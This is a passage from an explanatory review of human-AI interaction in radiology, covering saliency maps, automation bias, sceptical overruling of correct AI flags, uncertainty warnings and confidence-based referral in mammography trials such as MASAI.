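Participants in the same experiment ranked the written explanations highest and the maps lowest, slightly below no explanation. They thought the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the advice came from the same classifier. They were worst at rejecting errors when they saw written explanations, the display they liked best. They spent an average of 36.0 seconds on a case with advice alone, 39.6 with a map and 43.1 with a map and text.

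Other physicians also like having words with a picture. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports a survey of 33 physicians, who gave a box on the image with a written report the best ratings for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. About 88% of them thought it important for AI to explain its diagnosis, but across the methods tested, half trusted false diagnoses.

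### Heat maps from a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested the error-catching argument most directly, in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. They trained some models to rely on irrelevant features and showed clinicians heat maps that revealed this. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

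In 13 American states, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including the chest X-ray and laboratory results. They judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw heat maps with the AI's predictions and 231 saw the predictions alone. Without AI, participants were right 73% of the time. The table shows how much their accuracy changed with it.

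| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost when using the biased models, which was too little for the researchers to consider it a real effect. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases the patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice the problem, because the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the disease.

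This is strong evidence against relying on maps to protect hospital clinicians, but weaker evidence about radiologists. A radiologist might be more suspicious of a pneumonia model that highlighted the spine. The clinicians may also have misunderstood what the colours meant. Training might fix that, but the experiment did not test it.

### A heat map before the diagnosis

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, separated the effect of a map from the effect of the AI's diagnosis by showing the map first. The 94 participants were 40 radiographers, who take X-rays, and 54 students. For each of three X-ray examinations of an arm or hand, they judged whether there was an abnormality, first unaided, then with a heat map, and finally with the AI's yes-or-no diagnosis and its percentage confidence.

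The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. The table gives the participants' accuracy at each stage.

| Participants | AI's diagnosis | Unaided | After the heat map | After the diagnosis and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographers | Right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Radiographers | Wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| Students | Right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students | Wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |

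When the AI was right, the heat map had little effect on accuracy, but the diagnosis that followed raised it considerably. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell after the heat map and again after the diagnosis, so there is no sign that seeing the map first helped participants reject the error. The displayed confidence was not a reliable warning either, because it was 99.3% for one of the wrong answers.

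For examinations that showed an abnormality, the two groups' average accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after they saw the heat map (P = 0.015), then rose to 72.4% after they saw the AI's diagnosis. A map without a diagnosis may confuse readers because they cannot tell whether a highlighted area made the AI more or less likely to report an abnormality.

These results are rough. About 43% of the participants used a mobile phone, on which a fine fracture would be hard to see. Participants also judged the heat maps one image at a time but judged the AI's diagnosis for the whole examination, so the stages are not fully comparable.

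The AI's answer also mattered more than the map in an experiment described in the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a map made with SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over slightly altered copies of the image. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review counts this experiment among the minority of studies with a low risk of bias, but it does not report separate results for when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

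### Maps shown with a probability

Radiologists often see a saliency map and a probability together, which makes it hard to isolate the map's effect. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, readers looked for intussusception, a condition in which one part of a child's bowel slides into another. They received a Grad-CAM map and a prediction score at the same time, so either could have caused any change in their readings.

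Some products combine the saliency map and the probability in one picture. *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* describes a heat map from Lunit's chest X-ray software in which red means a high confidence score and blue a low one. A hospital that turned on this map would also give its radiologists a rough probability. They would need to know that the colour stands for confidence, which it does not on an ordinary saliency map.

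A mark and a number can also give different impressions of the same finding. The CT software in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* highlighted nodules in orange if it classified them as malignant. It also displayed how often such a classification was correct, which was only 38% even at the level labeled high confidence. Without the number, a radiologist might not realize that most of the orange nodules were benign.

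In the earlier experiments by Tang and Jungmann and their colleagues, adding an image overlay or heat map did not clearly improve accuracy.

Marks change how radiologists look at an image. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study, recorded radiologists' eye movements on chest X-rays with and without computer-aided detection (CAD). The display changed how long they looked at the X-ray and the lesion, how soon they first looked at the lesion, and how much of the lungs they covered. Coverage matters because a radiologist who goes straight to a highlighted area may search the rest of the image less thoroughly. Eye tracking could also show whether radiologists who accept a wrong finding examined the highlighted area and were convinced by it, or hardly examined it.

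### What has to be true for a map to expose errors

A map can help radiologists catch the model's errors only if all of the following are true:

1. **There is a map to look at.** Software that displays a map only for positive findings gives no warning when it misses one. The experiment by Kayser and colleagues did not cover missed findings, because the advice always named a finding and every error was a false alarm.

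2. **The map reflects what the model computed.** Some saliency methods fail basic tests of this, as described earlier. The boxes in the Johns Hopkins experiment and the arrows in Gaube and colleagues' came from radiologists, so neither experiment tested whether a real model's map would have been as informative.

3. **Maps for wrong answers look different from maps for right ones.** Chapagai and colleagues found little difference, in a test without human readers. With their convolutional network, fewer than 3% of positive calls had a map less concentrated on the chest than an even spread of colour would be. In Hanoi that means fewer than 35 maps, while 656 of the 1,160 positive calls were wrong. A radiologist who rejected a finding whenever the colour lay mostly outside the chest would have caught at most about 5% of the errors. Kayser and colleagues' experts did give explanations of wrong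 advice much lower ratings, but they had also judged for themselves whether the finding was there. Someone who already knows that a finding is absent does not need the map.

4. **The radiologist notices that the map is wrong and acts on it.** Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians mostly did not, even with heat maps meant to make the problem obvious. Some of Kayser and colleagues' participants apparently did: when they correctly rejected the AI's advice, they rated the map as more useful the less correct it was. Neither group consisted mainly of radiologists.

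5. **A convincing map does not make the radiologist less careful.** In the Johns Hopkins experiment, physicians agreed more quickly with boxes than with example images, even when the advice was wrong. Kayser and colleagues found that maps reduced accuracy when their quality did not match the advice, which includes good maps for wrong findings.

6. **The errors caught outweigh the correct findings rejected.** A radiologist who distrusts every odd-looking map will also reject some true findings. This would happen often with Chapagai and colleagues' vision transformer, for which between 21% and 51% of positive calls, depending on the hospital, had a Grad-CAM map less concentrated on the chest than an even spread. These maps hardly distinguished right calls from wrong ones.

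## When radiologists follow or overrule the output

A radiologist who doubts the AI's answer still has to decide whether to overrule it, and doing so is a mistake if the AI is right. The decision can turn out in four ways:

| | Radiologist follows the AI | Radiologist overrules the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Justified reliance | Unjustified rejection |
| **AI is wrong** | Automation bias, if the AI caused the error | Justified overruling |

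A radiologist can make the same mistake as the AI independently, so to show that the AI caused an error, researchers need to know what radiologists decide without it. For example, a clot too small for the software to detect may also be too small for the radiologist to notice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* counted a trainee's answer as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, whether or not the trainee would have given the same answer alone.

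An agreement rate is even less informative, because it counts both justified reliance and automation bias as agreement. Suppose software flags 100 scans at each of two hospitals, and 84 of the flags at each hospital are right. Radiologists at the first hospital accept the 84 right flags and reject the 16 wrong ones. Radiologists at the second accept all 16 wrong flags and 68 of the right ones, and reject the other 16 right flags. Both hospitals have an agreement rate of 84%, but the radiologists are right about all 100 scans at the first and only 68 at the second.

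In symbols, where a is the share of the AI's answers that are right:

agreement rate = a × (share of right answers followed) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong answers followed)

Even if a hospital knows a, many combinations of the other two shares give the same agreement rate. Separating them requires a reference standard.

### Wrong categories on mammograms

Researchers can measure both shares by giving radiologists some deliberately wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with 27 radiologists, who each assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

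| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not remove it. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggested category that was too high, which in practice could lead to unnecessary biopsies.

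The radiologists followed many wrong suggestions, but they also rejected some right ones. When the suggestion was right, a radiologist could be wrong only by choosing a different category, and the table shows that this happened about one time in five.

The difference between the last two columns may reflect both a gain in accuracy from right suggestions and a loss from wrong ones, so it doesn't measure the harm done by wrong suggestions alone. Separating the two effects would require readings made without any suggestion. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated.

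A press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), mentions showing the probability of each output as a possible safeguard, but Dratsch and colleagues did not compare this with showing the suggested category.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers, who looked for aneurysms (bulges in artery walls) on 20 brain scans with and without AI. On the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the rating "unremarkable" in 63.3% of readings without AI but only 23.3% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the comparison with unaided reading makes it much clearer here that the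 AI caused the errors.

### Missed cancers and false alarms

An AI's misses and false alarms can affect radiologists differently. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked 10 readers from the British breast screening programme to read 60 mammograms alone, then again with Lunit's software at least six weeks later. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The software marked every region it scored 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion, and displayed the score. The researchers chose cases that included 14 cancers the software missed and 14 healthy women for whom it raised false alarms.

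For cancers that the software missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. For women whom the software wrongly flagged, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so readers did better with the wrong marks than without AI.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the software placed three marks, two with scores of 35% and one with 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI. The displayed scores may explain the improvement, since a score of 35% may have reassured readers who had already noticed the same area and thought it looked worse. Taib and colleagues did not test marks without scores, so they could not confirm this.

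There is a simpler explanation for both results. If the readers recalled fewer women in the second round for any reason, their sensitivity would fall and their specificity would rise. Every reader worked without AI first, so the experiment cannot rule this out.

Regions that scored below 10 had no mark, so readers could not distinguish a score of 9 from a score of 0. A lower threshold would produce more marks, but cases with more marks took longer to read, with a median of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. Taib and colleagues want vendors to reduce misses without adding marks, which would require a better model as well as a different threshold.

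The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the software missed, the readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, interprets this as reduced search effort. The difference is small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so it is only weak evidence of why the readers missed the cancers.

### Rejecting the AI when it is right

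Radiologists can also be too sceptical. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined how a second reader responds to a first opinion from an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI rather than a person. But second readers dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. The AI also raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold, and the readers' scepticism towards it did not make up for them. Overall, final decisions were right 80.8% of the time when the AI read first and 85.0% when a person did.

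Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues' *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* reports a less direct sign of scepticism. In this Swedish-led trial, radiologists discussed flagged mammograms before deciding whom to recall. Among the women they recalled, those flagged by the AI were more likely to have cancer than those flagged by a radiologist. The AI's flags may have been better, but the radiologists may also have wanted stronger evidence before recalling a woman the AI had flagged. If so, they could have dismissed some cancers that they would have investigated after a colleague's flag.

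### A pulmonary embolism flag in daily use

These experiments used far more AI errors than radiologists would normally encounter. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues instead studied routine use of the pulmonary embolism software described earlier, which gives a label and, for positives, a heat map. Their data cover 117,063 CT scans that 389 radiologists interpreted between 2012 and 2024. The eight hospital sites introduced the software between August 2019 and July 2022, so only 53,880 of the scans have an AI prediction.

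| | Radiologist reported a clot | Radiologist reported no clot |
|---|---|---|
| **AI flagged a clot** | 8.92% (about 4,810 scans) | 1.74% (about 940) |
| **AI flagged none** | 1.57% (about 850) | 87.77% (about 47,290) |

This table does not show who was right. The researchers took each diagnosis from the radiologist's own report, and had no independent reference standard.

Averaged across radiologists, agreement with the AI was 84% when it flagged a clot and 97% when it did not. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily than positive ones. But the two kinds of disagreement were almost equally common, at about 940 and 850 scans. The percentages differ mainly because there were more than eight times as many negative results as positive ones.

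Two readers who never saw each other's answers could produce nearly the same figures. Suppose 10% of patients have a clot, and each reader independently detects 92% of the clots and clears 99% of the other patients. The second reader would agree with 84% of the first reader's positive results and 98% of the negative ones. The overall agreement rates are therefore not evidence that the AI influenced the radiologists.

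Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive flags in the first year but 12% by the second, and the rate then stayed roughly stable. They continued to report a clot in 2% to 3% of the scans that the AI had not flagged.

### Learning or growing deference

Radiologists may reject fewer flags because they have learned from patients' later tests that the flags were usually right, or because they have stopped checking them as carefully. The table shows two invented histories of 100 flags a year. The rejection rate falls from 30% to 12% in both.

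| | Right flags accepted | Right flags rejected | Wrong flags accepted | Wrong flags rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning, year 1 | 70 | 18 | 0 | 12 |
| Learning, year 2 | 88 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Deference, year 1 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Deference, year 2 | 70 | 0 | 18 | 12 |

In the first history, radiologists diagnose 18 clots in the second year that they would previously have dismissed. In the second, they diagnose clots in 18 patients who have none, and those patients may receive blood thinners they don't need and risk bleeding. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues acknowledge that their data fit both explanations. They add that hospitals may have encouraged radiologists to agree with the AI to avoid missed diagnoses and liability.

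Neither explanation fits the rate of diagnosis very well. The AI flagged about 11% of scans, so an 18-point fall in the rejection rate should add about 2 clot diagnoses per 100 scans, whether the extra diagnoses are right or wrong. The researchers saw no clear change in the diagnosis rate. It varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, which could hide a rise of that size, but the flags or the people reading them may also have changed. Five of the eight sites adopted the software near the end of the first year or later, and the vendor improved the interface over that time.

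Follow-up scans offer limited evidence about whether the radiologist or the AI was right when they disagreed. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI prediction, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. The table shows what happened after a disagreement, but the reported percentages imply that it covers only about 74 patients.

| First scan | Later scan: both found a clot | Later scan: neither found a clot | Later scan: only the radiologist found one |
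|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI found a clot | 30.8% | 65.4% | Up to 3.8% |
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 14.6% | 54.2% | 31.2% |

The 30.8% is an uncertain measure of how often the radiologists wrongly dismissed a clot, because a new clot can form between scans and an old one can dissolve during treatment. Doctors also choose whom to scan again, so these patients may not resemble the rest.

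Radiologists differed widely in how often they rejected positive flags. In the first year, the 5% who disagreed most rejected at least about 65% of them. That figure fell to about 30% by year two, then rose to about 50% by year five, while the median fell from about 20% to zero. Some of this variation must be chance. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, or about seven positive flags a year at the average flag rate. Rejecting two more would therefore raise the rejection rate by nearly 30 points.

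Women accepted 88.4% of positive flags and men 82.0% (P = 0.037). Experience made no clear difference, unlike in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Radiologists who moved the cursor over the flagged image for an average of 26% of alerts accepted 91% of flags. The groups who did so for 8% and 45% of alerts each accepted about 81%. The 8% group may have relied on their own reading, while the 45% group may have inspected the AI's evidence and found reasons to reject it.

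The effect on patients is also unclear. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged, but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.34% to 5.13% of patients, a larger rise than chance would easily explain. One-year mortality was almost the same before and after. Because the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75% and the later period included the COVID-19 pandemic, the comparison cannot show whether the software helped or harmed patients.

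A hospital could check whether its radiologists are learning when to trust the AI or just deferring to it by having experts reread a sample of each year's scans with accepted and rejected flags, without seeing the AI's output or the original report. If the experts confirmed fewer of the accepted flags in later years, and the software and patients had not changed, deference would be more likely than learning. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI's output too little weight after using it briefly, but radiologists might still defer to an AI more over years of use.

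### Reading before seeing the AI

The simplest proposed remedy is for radiologists to make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's output. The breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane recommends this in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, but his own experiment suggests that it does not protect radiologists very well.

In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (2026), Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, with an AI's suggested category, and with both that category and a Grad-CAM map. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the suggestions up or down by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, readers who saw a wrong suggestion before deciding followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they saw it after an initial reading, they changed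 their answer to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The difference of 2.2 percentage points has a margin of error of about 10 points, before accounting for the small number of readers.

The two figures may also measure slightly different things. The first may include readers who would have made the same error without seeing the suggestion, while the second is meant to count only readers who abandoned a correct answer. If so, the comparison overstates how much reading the image first protected against error.

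Adding the map cut the two rates to 17.8% and 17.2%, a much better result than in most of the experiments on saliency maps. However, the researchers altered the suggestions but apparently not the maps. A map may therefore have fitted the model's original answer better than the wrong one on the screen, a clue that radiologists would not get when the model makes a real error. The session with maps also came last, when the radiologists had more experience with the AI.

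In the earlier prostate MRI experiment, radiologists were also almost equally accurate whether they saw the AI's answer before or after making their own diagnosis, although other parts of the procedure changed as well.

A better reason to read the scan before seeing the AI's output is that it leaves a record of what the radiologist thought without AI. A hospital could compare these records with patients' eventual diagnoses to count how often the AI corrected a mistake and how often it caused one. For a similar reason, Pesapane recommends writing a line about every disagreement.

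Asking radiologists why they changed their minds would add useful detail. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees read mammograms before seeing the AI's output. When they changed a category, they said about equally often that the AI had shown them something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. Even after an initial reading, trainees could still take reassurance from the AI without finding anything new in the image.

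### Warnings that the AI is unsure

Another remedy is to tell radiologists when the AI is likely to be wrong. At the RSNA conference that ended on December 3, 2026, Kim, Kim, Bahl and Do presented a system that puts each mammogram in one of three zones. In two of them the software considers its positive or negative answer reliable, and in the third it tells radiologists to rely on their own judgement. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports these results:

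| Reading condition | Mean sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| Standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| AI with three zones | 95.0% | 94.6% |

The negative predictive value is the share of negative readings that are correct. In ordinary screening it would exceed 99% even without AI, because so few women have cancer. The test set must therefore have contained many more cancers than usual. Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

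Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing bands with radiologists. According to Bahl, standard mammography software gives a score for malignancy but doesn't indicate how reliable the score is. The zones both simplified that score and added an estimate of its reliability, so the gain doesn't show that bands are better than a calibrated probability. Bahl wants larger studies before drawing firm conclusions.

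Warnings could also make radiologists more likely to accept the errors that get no warning. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors and radiologists accept 4 of them. A warning system is then added that flags 6 of the 10 as uncertain. Radiologists reject all 6 but accept the other 4 because the software labeled them reliable, so the number of accepted errors is still 4. This is a realistic concern, because high confidence increased over-reliance in the breast ultrasound experiment described earlier. A test of warnings should separately report radiologists' performance on AI errors that got no warning.

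The accuracy of a warning system can also drift after deployment, and radiologists used to a good system may not notice. In an editorial quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases.

### Keeping the AI's result out of the record

Radiologists may hesitate to overrule an AI if its answer stays in the patient's file, where jurors might later see it. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether radiologists decide differently when the result is deleted. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. In three sessions, the radiologists saw "normal" or "abnormal" from a supposed AI program, which wrongly cleared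 4 patients with cancer and flagged 8 without it.

The table shows the errors that five radiologists made on those 12 cases. The researchers excluded a sixth, who had begun to suspect the purpose of the experiment.

| What the radiologists saw and were told | Cancers missed | Unnecessary follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result, kept in the record | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result, deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
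| AI result, kept, with a box around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results caused many errors whether radiologists expected the hospital to keep the results or delete them. When they expected deletion, unnecessary follow-up fell by 5.5 percentage points (P = 0.03), but that is only about 2 of 40 readings. Missed cancers fell by about 1 of 20 readings, which could be due to chance (P = 0.13).

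The box appeared to help more with cancers the software missed (P = 0.04), which is odd because the software drew boxes only on X-rays it called abnormal, so these cancers had none. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes saved radiologists effort on other X-rays, leaving them more attention for the missed cancers. But radiologists always saw the boxes on their fourth reading of the same images, which could also explain the improvement.

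The radiologists knew that they were taking part in research and could not be sued for an error. Deleting the AI's results from the file might matter more in practice, where a recorded disagreement could have consequences. But a hospital needs those results to find out whether its radiologists are following wrong results or rejecting right ones. It could keep them in a separate audit file, which Bernstein and colleagues did not test, but radiologists might then be just as reluctant to disagree with the AI.

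## Using the model's confidence to decide who reads the scan

In selective referral, software uses the model's score to decide whether a scan goes to the AI alone, to one radiologist or to two. Radiologists don't need to see the score, which avoids the errors they make when they combine a displayed probability with their own reading. But in versions that send some scans to the AI alone, nobody looks at those scans.

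### A rule with two thresholds

The simplest rule for a screening programme has a lower threshold, L, and an upper one, U:

1. The model gives the examination a score.
2. If the score is below L, the software reports the examination as normal.
3. If the score is above U, the software recalls the woman for more tests.
4. If the score is between L and U, two radiologists read the examination as usual.

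This rule has the same structure as Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds, with the radiologists' reading as the further test. The reading is worthwhile only where it could change the decision. The rule needs a score rather than just a yes-or-no label, but the score does not have to be a calibrated probability. A hospital can count the cancers among past examinations in each range of scores and set the thresholds accordingly.

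Suppose 600 of 1,000 screening examinations score below L, 380 between L and U, and 20 above U. The table shows the number of readings under four rules, excluding discussions after a disagreement.

| Rule | Below L | Between | Above U | Total readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read everything | 1,200 | 760 | 40 | 2,000 |
| AI decides below L and above U | 0 | 760 | 0 | 760 |
| AI decides only below L | 0 | 760 | 40 | 800 |
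| One radiologist below L, two elsewhere | 600 | 760 | 40 | 1,400 |

The last rule saves the least work, but no woman's result depends on the software alone. It would save no work in the United States, where only one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

### Who should decide each chest X-ray

Agarwal and colleagues used their chest X-ray experiment to calculate the best allocation of cases. For each value of the AI's probability, they compared the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who saw the AI's prediction, and chose the option with the lowest total cost:

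m × expected loss + cost of the radiologist's time

Here m is the cost in dollars of a missed diagnosis. A false positive counts as half a miss in the expected loss, in line with the radiologists' recommendations. A radiologist's time cost $10 per case with or without AI, and the AI was free.

A reading is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the expected loss by more than 10/m. If a miss costs $100, the radiologist would have to prevent the equivalent of one miss in every 10 cases, so the AI would decide almost every case alone. If a miss costs $10,000, preventing the equivalent of one in every 1,000 is enough.

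The main results are for airspace opacity. Even when misses were weighted very heavily, the best allocation involved a radiologist in only 51% of cases, and in most of those the radiologist did not see the AI's prediction. Radiologists reading every case alone took 2.8 minutes per patient and made errors equivalent to about 12.4 misses per 100 cases. The allocation that minimized errors lowered that figure and also saved $4.90 per case, because about half the cases needed no radiologist.

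Radiologists who saw the AI's prediction were rarely the best option. When the predicted probability was low, seeing it helped them, but the AI alone was even more accurate and took no radiologist time. When the prediction was uncertain, seeing it made radiologists less accurate, and unaided radiologists did best.

This result would change if radiologists were perfectly Bayesian. Seeing the AI's prediction would never make their decisions worse on average, and reading a scan costs the same with or without it, so there would be no reason to hide the prediction. The AI would decide alone only to save radiologists' time. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, if a miss costs $10,000, the AI would still decide 21% of cases, because a Bayesian radiologist would have reached the same decision. The case for separating radiologists from the AI therefore depends on the errors they currently make when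 using its predictions, and it would weaken if training corrected those errors.

The calculation covers only one finding at a time. If the AI rules out an opacity on a chest X-ray but a radiologist still has to check the same image for a fracture, the hospital saves little or no time. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read their share of the cases as they did in the experiment, although they might behave differently if they knew that the AI had handled the easy cases. The results for other findings were similar, but all the results depend on the verdicts of an expert panel.

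### Letting the AI decide only when it is certain

Sarah Verboom and colleagues applied the idea to mammograms in *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (2025). Their model gave each examination a probability of malignancy and a measure of how uncertain that probability was. According to Healthcare in Europe, when the model was certain, the examination counted as normal if the probability was below a threshold, and the woman would be recalled if it was above. Two radiologists read all the other examinations.

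The researchers tested eight measures of uncertainty, according to HealthDay's *AI mammography interpretation model with uncertainty quantifications can reduce radiologist workload* (2025). The strategy in Healthcare in Europe's account used the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region. For a probability p, entropy is:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when the probability p is 50%, 0.93 when p is 35%, and 0.14 when p is either 2% or 98%. A limit on entropy therefore works like a pair of thresholds on the probability. With a limit of 0.14, for example, the model would count as certain only when p is below 2% or above 98%. Entropy calculated from an average probability also doesn't reflect how much the models disagree. The two X-rays in the earlier example of five models would both have an entropy of 0.93, although the models agreed closely on only one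 of them.

AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports that the data came from the Dutch screening programme and covered 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women between 2003 and 2018. They included 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers, diagnosed between screening rounds. Under the rule, radiologists would have read 61.9% of the examinations and the AI would have decided the other 38.1%. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025) reports that recall and cancer detection rates were comparable to those of standard double reading. The AI would have missed one cancer that radiologists had found at screening, in a 52-year-old woman whom they recalled after arbitration.

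The rule's advantage came from choosing the right cases. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that on examinations where the AI was certain, it separated cancers from normal results nearly as well as two radiologists did.

The study was retrospective, so the rule affected nobody's care. For the uncertain examinations, the researchers could use the radiologists' original decisions. But if the AI would have recalled a woman whom the radiologists had sent home, she had no follow-up tests at the time to show whether the recall was justified. Verboom told RSNA that some women might eventually go home without a radiologist seeing their mammogram, but added, "We're not there yet." In an interview with AJMC (2025), Verboom said she expected the method to work elsewhere, but with different numbers.

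### The Swedish MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested a more cautious rule, under which a radiologist read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, one radiologist read each examination in the AI group that Transpara scored from 1 to 9, and two read each examination that it scored 10. If the software could not produce a score, two radiologists read the examination without AI.

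The radiologists saw the AI's score in their worklist and beside the images for every examination. For scores of 8 to 10, the software could mark suspicious regions, each with its own score from 1 to 98. Radiologists read these images first without the marks and then with them. The software flagged roughly the top 1% of examinations as "10H", and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

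The table shows the results by score for the 39,996 women in the first analysis of the AI group, apart from 306 whose examinations had no score.

| Score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 72.3 |

In this analysis, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it (P = 0.052). In both groups, 1.5% of women had a false alarm. Radiologists made 44.3% fewer readings in the AI group (46,345 versus 83,231). For the whole trial, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

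Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. About half of the additional cancers in the first analysis were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are often more dangerous than those found at screening.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result shows that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse, but not that it reduced interval cancers.

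Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. Most of the improvement came from finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, not from the drop of 0.21 interval cancers per 1,000. If some of the additional cancers were harmless, finding them still raised the sensitivity. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science that the interval cancer rate is a very good substitute measure for deaths from breast cancer, but the trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

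### The German PRAIM study

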